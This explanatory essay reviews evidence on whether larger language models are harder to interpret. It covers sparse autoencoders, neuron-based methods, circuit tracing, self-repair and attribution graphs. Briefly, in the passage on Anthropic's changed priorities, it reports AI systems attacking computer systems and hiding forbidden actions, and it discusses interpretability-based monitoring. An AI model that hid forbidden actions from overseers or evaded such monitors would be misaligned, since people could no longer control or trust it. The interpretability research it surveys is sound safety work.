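|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Parts lack single meanings | How well a short description of a part predicts its activations on new text | Poor predictions, especially in larger models | Good predictions at every size |
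| 3. An explanation must cover the parts that mattered | How much worse an explanation predicts new cases when it leaves out some of those parts | Errors rise sharply | Errors barely change |
| 4. Work outgrows tools | Hours and computation needed to reach a fixed level of completeness, by model size and by year | Cost for the largest models rises each year | Cost stays level or falls |

The current dispute over premise 2 is largely about what counts as one meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have a single meaning. In his view, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. Hindustan Times reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

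For Qwen3-32B, a newer model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata puts the figure at roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Nanda objects, in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. "Pointed shapes" is a broad description, and a broad enough description will fit almost any neuron.

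Predicting activations on new inputs is a better test than judging whether a description sounds right, but the result depends on how hard the new inputs are. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, people scored about 80% for every model when the images came from ordinary photographs, and much lower when the task was harder. A test for language models should therefore include text that activates a neuron only weakly. Even a plainly labelled part of a model can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

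Experiments can settle only part of premise 3. Researchers can find the smallest circuit that still performs a task by ablation, or switching off components to see what the model can no longer do. If circuits for the same task stay the same size as models grow, the explanation of that task need not get longer, just as the bank's explanation stays one row long. But experiments can't settle how much of the circuit an explanation has to cover, because that depends on how the explanation will be used. Leaving out 5% may be harmless for someone fixing a common error but unacceptable for someone looking for Nanda's rare combination of neurons.

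ARC's method provides one possible way to measure the work in premise 4. It compares the errors of two estimates that use the same amount of computation, one deduced from the model's parameters and the other from random sampling. Researchers could repeat the comparison with larger models and newer tools. The largest open-weight models have grown about 2.2-fold a year since mid-2025. If the work of interpreting a model grows in proportion to its parameter count, tools have to become about 2.2 times as productive each year to keep up, or nearly five times if the work grows with the square of the parameter count.

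Barez and colleagues present the widening gap as a risk but give no rate for it. Cammarata's two figures for GPT-2 XL suggest that tools have improved a lot in three years, but he counted neurons rather than hours of work, and he may have applied a looser standard the second time. He also had help from modern AI tools. If better models can do more of the interpreting, the progress that makes models harder to explain also saves researchers work, and premise 4 could be true in some years and false in others.

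## Finding what a large model represents

Researchers need parts that they can describe one at a time to describe a model's mechanism. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong parts because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. Most of the field turned to features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something, and trained separate networks to extract them. This worked on large models, but it became more expensive as the models grew and always left something out. In late 2026, several researchers went back to neurons, and Anthropic reported that a full account was no longer its main goal.

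### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation is a pair of numbers, and the network has to record three topics: chemistry, football and poetry. There aren't enough neurons for each topic to have its own, but the network can give the topics directions 120 degrees apart, with chemistry at (1, 0), football at (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry at (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a topic is present, the next layer multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the topic's direction and adds the two products.

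| Topics present | Activation | Chemistry reads | Football reads | Poetry reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry and football | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one topic present, the network gets the right answer if it replaces negative readings with zero. With two topics present, the reading for each is half its true strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if no topic were present. These errors, called interference, are a drawback of superposition.

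Interference matters little if the three topics rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with any topic have more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of tokens. Superposition therefore works best for rare features, which include most specific concepts.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one can respond to several concepts. The first neuron has the value 1 for chemistry and −0.5 for both football and poetry. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives an example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". All three neurons fire for a cat on a chair, but they also all fire for a cat with some bread.

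Larger models have more room to represent features in separate directions. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-3 model, and about 0.009 in the 12,288 dimensions of the largest. A wider model would therefore have less interference between features, unless it also stored many more of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

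A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that OpenAI used on GPT-4. Training goes through four steps for each token.

1. Encode: multiply the activation by a grid of weights to get one score for every feature in the dictionary.
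2. Keep a few: leave the k highest scores as they are and set all the others to zero.
3. Rebuild: multiply each remaining score by that feature's direction and add up the results.
4. Penalise the error: measure the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original, and adjust the weights and directions to reduce it.

With x for the activation, z for the scores and b for a learned offset,

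z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b

error = ‖x − rebuilt x‖²

If the dictionary consists of the three directions above, with k = 1 and no offset, the activation (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 for chemistry, −0.36 for football and −0.54 for poetry. The autoencoder keeps only the chemistry score and rebuilds the activation as (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.01.

No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. Because it can use only a few per token, it does best with directions that recur across many texts, and people can often interpret these. Earlier versions had no fixed k and instead penalized the total strength of the active features, which also made every feature's measured strength slightly too low.

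The second network can be larger than the model it explains. Each feature needs one row of weights for encoding and another for rebuilding. For a model as wide as GPT-3, a dictionary of 16 million features would have about 390 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3, and would cover the activations at only one point in the network. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. Storing activations of GPT-3's width for that many tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about a petabyte. According to Strad's forum post summarising a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, shuffling petabytes of data became a bottleneck, and the team had to redesign its methods to remove it.

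### Naming a feature

The directions that training produces have no names. To name the feature a direction represents, researchers collect passages in which the feature is strongly active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can then test the name by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other text.

OpenAI automated both steps in 2023, on neurons rather than features. The team gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations, and it generated a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and most explanations scored poorly. In tests on models of different sizes, explanations scored lower for larger models, possibly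 because later layers are harder to explain.

This is direct evidence that larger models are harder to interpret, but the result also depends on the explainer. Cammarata's figure of 1.7% for GPT-2 XL comes from this project, which he started, and uses its most generous measure. His later figure for the same network is about 70%, so the lower figure mostly reflected the tools and the standard. Nobody has published a repeat of the comparison with the newer tools, so the downward trend with size may also reflect the tools and the standard.

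The score could also be high for an explanation that was too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also predicts activity on every other "stop". Larger dictionaries contain more specific features, so this mistake is more common with them.

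As a check that takes less computation, Gao and colleagues turned each feature of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, into a set of word patterns and measured the patterns' precision and recall. Precision is the share of the patterns' matches where the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's active cases that the patterns match. One feature had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%. Another, which was active on various dates, codes and numbers, had a precision of 6% and a recall of 5%. Word patterns can't express an idea like "sarcasm", so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, but it does show that finding a plausible pattern in some examples isn't enough to explain the feature.

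### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through, and fitted a scaling law to the error. They divide the error by that of a trivial method that always guesses the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For a dictionary of n features with k active at a time,

error = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

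With 32 active features, this simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20

The table gives the law's predictions. The largest dictionary that the team trained had 16 million features, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

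Adding features to an autoencoder's dictionary brings quickly diminishing returns. With 32 active features, halving the removable part of the error takes about 70 times as many features in the dictionary. The number of training tokens needed before an autoencoder stops improving also grew as n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of features in the dictionary, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute.

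To measure the effect of the remaining error, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, and it shows the dictionary recovering 98.2% of performance. The 10% figure is more informative, because setting the activations to zero ruins a model's predictions almost completely, so even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison. If the avoidable part of GPT-4's loss shrinks with the sixth root of compute, as in the Chinchilla data, the substitution raises that part by nearly half.

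The team then varied the size of the model under study, using smaller models with the same design and training set-up as GPT-4. With 32 active features in each case, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also smaller for larger models, so adding features reduced their error more slowly. With an exponent of 0.163, halving the removable error takes 70 times as many features; with a hypothetical exponent of 0.12, it would take over 300 times as many.

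Among results on features, this is the best support for the claim that larger models are harder to interpret, because the models differed in little besides size. But part of the effect could come from fixing the number of features per token at 32, which leaves more out if a larger model uses more features on each token. The experiment also measures only how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, so each feature of the larger model might be just as easy for a person to understand.

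### What Anthropic's dictionary left out

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time. Lee (2024) explains in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that this mattered because much earlier work had used models like GPT-2, which were too small for real applications, while people were using Sonnet every day. Anthropic found features for immunology, coding errors, racism, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge.

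They also tested whether the features affected behaviour, because a feature could match a concept in the text without the model using it. When they added the Golden Gate Bridge feature to the model's activations for every word, the model brought up the bridge in answer to any question. Anthropic let the public try this version for a day.

The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only 12 million of them were active at least once in 10 million tokens. Autoencoders often waste capacity on such dead features. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without special measures, and cut the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by changing how they initialized and trained it.

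Anthropic said the features it found covered only a small subset of the concepts Sonnet had learned. For example, Sonnet could list every borough of London when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic said that finding the full set with the same method would take far more compute than training the model had taken.

Autoencoders learn features roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in text, so the features they miss tend to be those for the rarest concepts. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.5, reaching concepts ten times as rare takes a dictionary 4.6 times as large. This is a serious problem for safety because the feature that an investigator most wants to find, such as one for deceiving the model's developers, might be active in very few texts.

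Enthusiasm for these dictionaries faded in 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams mapping the same model got different dictionaries, and that features looked vaguer on closer inspection. A feature labeled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no clear connection to religion. Attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

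### The error that no dictionary removes

In the law for GPT-4, the error levels off at 18% to 20% however many features the dictionary has. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor. They suggested that activations might contain noise, or some structure that a short sum of features can't express. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) quotes Chris Olah's warning that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

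Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of autoencoders trained on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activation. This part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it includes features the autoencoder had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

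Curved structures could explain the constant part. A network might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild any point on the circle exactly if two of them are active at a time. But an autoencoder trained to keep few features active may instead cover the circle with many directions and use one at a time. With ideal scaling, 4 such directions leave an average error of 18%, 8 leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Adding more directions keeps reducing the error slightly, but a person reading the dictionary would find 24 separate features instead of one circle.

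*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes how concepts represented as curves affect a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each new feature goes wherever it reduces the error most. If covering a common curve more finely keeps reducing the error more than representing the next rare concept, most of the dictionary goes to the curve. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct ones. When the artificial curves also varied in thickness, the autoencoders soon stopped adding directions to cover them, and the problem disappeared. Michaud and colleagues left open whether the problem occurs in real models.

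Real networks provide stronger evidence about the floor. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also measured the shape of the activations in each layer. This shape predicted how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, including in layers left out of the fit, and was a better predictor than a layer's depth alone.

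Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces to separate causes that vary together in a real network. The number of independent ways a point could move on a surface determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the surface's curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. In Gemma 2, they could estimate this error floor only in the few layers with dictionaries of three or more sizes, where it followed the same pattern.

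This work explains the error floor but doesn't show that it rises with model size, because nobody has shown that larger models' activations are more curved. Part of the difficulty also comes from the method, which describes activations with a dictionary of straight directions. If a set of activations forms a circle, the dictionary needs dozens of entries to describe it and still has some error, even though a person who knows the shape can describe it in one sentence.

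### The return to neurons

Researchers may not need a second network if neurons have clear meanings of their own. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they do, and that superposition is not the reason neurons look confusing. By his estimate, roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

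Cammarata's alternative explanation is that a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think these meanings were unrelated.

Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated concepts, whereas in Cammarata's account it should cover a broader concept, such as all cars, which a larger network would split among neurons for particular kinds of car. He trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original model was easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he changed the design and kept the size and training data the same. In a passage that thezvi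 quotes, he concludes that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

This contradicts the usual expectation about size, but most of the controlled evidence comes from image models, and Cammarata judged the neurons himself. He also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one meaning and on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge could count as separate meanings.

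In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more strictly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts for each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The team also switched off neurons and substituted activations guessed from the descriptions. Where the neurons were strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

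These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds right, though some are still easy. The 95% figure comes from distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is rarely on the right topic. A 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible either. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss is only about 1.5% higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla did clearly better on tests. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the results hold for the leading laboratories' undisclosed designs.

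Work at Anthropic also supports the return to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on text about John the Evangelist and also on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

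Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text in open-weight models. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

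Even if every neuron had a single meaning, there would still be superposition in the row of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each neuron adds its own direction to this row, and there are far more neurons than numbers in the row, so the directions have to overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a width of 1,600, which is 192 neurons for each number in the row. In GPT-3 the figure is 384. In models of this design, the crowding increases with the number of layers. Researchers who study neurons avoid having to untangle the row, but they still have to describe millions of neurons and work out how those neurons combine.

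### From a full account to translation into text

Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic changed its interpretability team's goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, and the team now favours research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

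Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025. Nanda and Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), describe it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with capability than with parameter counts. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete map of its representations.

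Anthropic finds it more tractable to have a separate model describe a network's activations, the numbers computed inside it, in ordinary language. An investigator can ask about one moment in one conversation and read the description without first building and labelling a dictionary of millions of features. But the separate model can also be wrong, and a reader can't tell from a fluent description what it left out. Anthropic already uses these descriptions to monitor its deployed models, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

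## Tracing how a large model computes an answer

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know more than what its neurons or features represent. They look for the circuit that carries out the task, usually by changing a component and observing the effect on the output. This has worked to some extent on models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, but the explanations were incomplete for both the smallest and the largest.

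### How a small model picks "Mary"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", where the right name is "Mary". They focused on the model's 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

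Activation patching tests whether a particular head contributes to this gap:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the gap.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer, and save each head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure the gap again. If it shrinks, the head was supplying information about the names.

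Wang and colleagues also limited the replacement to chosen routes through the network, such as the direct route from a head to the output. This separates a head's direct effect from its influence on other heads.

The simplest way to ablate a component, or switch it off, is to set its output to zero. But later components may depend on its usual output, so zeroing it can itself cause errors. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name appears at that point in the sentence, but not which name.

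The researchers worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position. Inhibition heads use that position to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The remaining heads support or partly counteract these steps.

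When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the gap was still 87% of its original size. The circuit also gave them a prediction to test: if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model rated "John" the likelier answer 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. This is good evidence that the explanation is broadly right, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

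The explanation is still incomplete. If the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit alone as to the whole model. This held for random selections of heads. But a search for the worst cases found selections where the two results differed by up to 87% of the original gap, so heads outside the circuit must also be able to help compute the answer. The team also left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined.

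### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found one reason for the mismatch when they ablated all three name-mover heads together. These heads copy the answer to the output, so the gap should have collapsed, but it shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. They guessed that GPT-2 had learned this redundancy because dropout switched off random parts of it during training.

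*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair with a very simple model:

output = main component + backup component

Suppose the main component normally contributes 3 and the backup contributes nothing, so the output is 3. When a researcher removes the main component, the backup contributes 3 instead, so the output stays the same. This test makes the main component appear to have no effect, although it normally produces the entire output.

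Ablation can also miss an active component because of erasure, in which a later component subtracts whatever the first one contributes. The net contribution is then zero whether or not the first component is ablated. Self-repair and erasure give the same ablation result, so finding no effect doesn't prove that a component is idle. Measuring a component's direct contribution to the output distinguishes both cases from an idle component, but the researcher then has to examine what later components do with that contribution.

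Self-repair complicates the claim that larger models are harder to interpret, because it can make a model look simpler than it is. If larger models had more backups, researchers who ablated one component at a time would find fewer important components in them. To expose a backup, researchers have to remove it together with the main component, and they don't know in advance which components to pair.

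### Too many combinations to test

A model with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of components and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. The table gives these counts for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 13.1 million |
| Groups of three | 487,344 | 22.4 billion |
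| Subsets | 2 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁵⁴¹ |

If each test took a tenth of a second, testing every pair of attention heads would take 17 minutes for GPT-2 small and 15 days for Chinchilla. Testing every group of three in Chinchilla would take 71 years. No computer could test every subset of heads in either model. Wang and colleagues could not check even the 67 million subsets of their 26-head circuit.

These counts rise much faster than the number of heads, which itself rises more slowly than the number of parameters. Chinchilla has roughly 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only 36 times as many heads. Most combinations probably don't matter, and AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that search only for the influential ones.

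One such method is SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed for the words in a prompt. Their example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" both look negative, but together they are praise. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a model scores the sentence +1 with both words or with neither, and −1 with only one of them. The interaction between the words is

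(score with both − score with "never" only − score with "fails" only + score with neither) / 4

which is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1. The average effect of each word alone is zero, so a method that scores words one at a time would miss the interaction entirely.

SPEX relies on earlier findings that neural networks have few large interactions and that these usually involve fewer than five inputs. The algorithm hides different sets of words from the model and records how the model's output changes. Kang and colleagues designed the sets so that all possible interactions are summed into a few hundred totals. When large interactions are rare, many totals contain only one of them. Hiding further sets of words flips the sign of such a total or leaves it the same, depending on which words interact, so the pattern of flips identifies those words. The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which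 recover a message from a noisy signal.

With 100 inputs there are 75 million groups of five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs of the model. Because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, 1,000 inputs need about 1.5 times as many runs as 100. This assumes that the number of large interactions stays the same. If larger models have many more of them, each total includes more large interactions and the method needs more runs.

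In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by another factor of ten. They noticed that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, the smaller groups inside it usually do too, so an algorithm can build up from small groups to larger ones. They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using history questions. It was better at choosing which heads to keep than a method that scored each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the late layers than in the early ones.

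Butler and colleagues searched only three neighbouring layers at a time, however, so they could not find a backup 20 layers away. Their method shows which heads work together but not what they compute. They describe it as a step before circuit analysis, and note that interactions are harder for people to read than separate scores.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied techniques used on small models to Chinchilla. They studied how it chooses the right letter, A, B, C or D, when answering a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla scored 68% on the exam questions of MMLU, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller versions also failed when the question merely asked which option matched a given word, so only the largest of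 the three models had a circuit for this task to study.

The end of the circuit was fairly easy to find because the model's final scores are, apart from a scaling step, a sum of contributions from its heads and feed-forward blocks. The team could therefore calculate every component's direct contribution from one run per question. Of 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) made up 80% of the total positive contribution. When the team inserted the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter, which confirms that these components largely determine the answer.

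The most important heads attend to the four letters and copy the right one. Earlier heads help by moving information about the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these "correct letter" heads represent a position in a list, such as "second item". They built a simplified version of the heads' attention that used only three dimensions, and it worked as well as the original with the usual labels.

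With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads therefore seem to represent something between "second item" and "the letter B", but the team found no concise description that fit. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the team patched them, which they could not satisfactorily explain. Self-repair may have distorted other results. The team did not trace most of the earlier circuit or study how the model determines the right answer.

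The techniques for locating components thus transferred to Chinchilla, but the techniques for explaining them worked only partly. Size does not account for all of this difficulty, since GPT-2 small also had components that nobody could explain, and the two models were studied on different tasks. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output and two that oppose it, compared with 45 components in Chinchilla, but they ignored feed-forward blocks and used a different cut-off. Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the work is very laborious and that researchers should automate it.

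### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has automated part of this tracing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement's results differ from the model's. They then calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, and discard the features and links that hardly affect the output.

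In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The corrections make the numbers match for a particular prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Discarding the weaker features cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, which people have to group and label by hand.

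In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. There is also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, the team suppressed the Texas features in the model and activated features for California instead, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

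The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key steps in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments that check it. In its announcement, Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort per circuit for prompts of only tens of words.

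Longer prompts would take far more work to trace. About 100 features are active for each token, so a prompt of 10 tokens has around 1,000 active features and up to 500,000 links between them. A text of 1,000 tokens has 100 times as many active features and 10,000 times as many possible links. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the work even if the number of parameters stays the same.

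The graphs also take the attention patterns as given and leave out how the model computes them, a step that mattered in both earlier circuits. They therefore show what information moves from one token to another, but not why it moves. A graph of the "Mary" sentence could show heads copying "Mary" to the output, but not how the model had ruled out "John".

None of this measures the effect of size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many parameters Claude 3.5 Haiku has, and one model's success rate of one quarter doesn't indicate the rate for a larger model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for open-weight models. Researchers could use it to compare success rates across a family of models that differ only in size.

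### Six models, two designs

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, did compare models of different sizes, using a simpler measure. He ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's ability at a task. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. The tasks were the "Mary" task, completing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France.

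The models came from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. The table gives the counts for each model, using facts that all the models in its family recalled correctly.

| Model | Heads | "Mary" task | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
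| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For the smallest Qwen model on facts, Venkatesh's text gives eight ablations where his table gives one.

He concludes that the type of attention predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. He adds that most leading models may be easier to study than people assume, because they now use grouped-query attention or something similar. The difference between the families is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that attention type explains it.

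An ablation may disable more heads in the Qwen family than in the Pythia family. Each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B serves seven heads. Venkatesh's description suggests that ablating a head there switches off the shared values, which would disable all seven. Six ablations could then affect up to 42 of the model's 784 heads, or 5.4%, compared with 28 of 1,024, or 2.7%, in Pythia-6.9B. Counted this way, the Qwen circuit might be no more concentrated than the Pythia one.

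Another problem is that, in the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing part of it may impair how the model processes any text. It would be surprising if one layer contained the circuits for two such different tasks, and general damage is a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2 small, which could still do the "Mary" task after any single feed-forward block other than the first was removed. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm. But the control should have been another head in the first layer, or a test of whether the model could still predict ordinary text.

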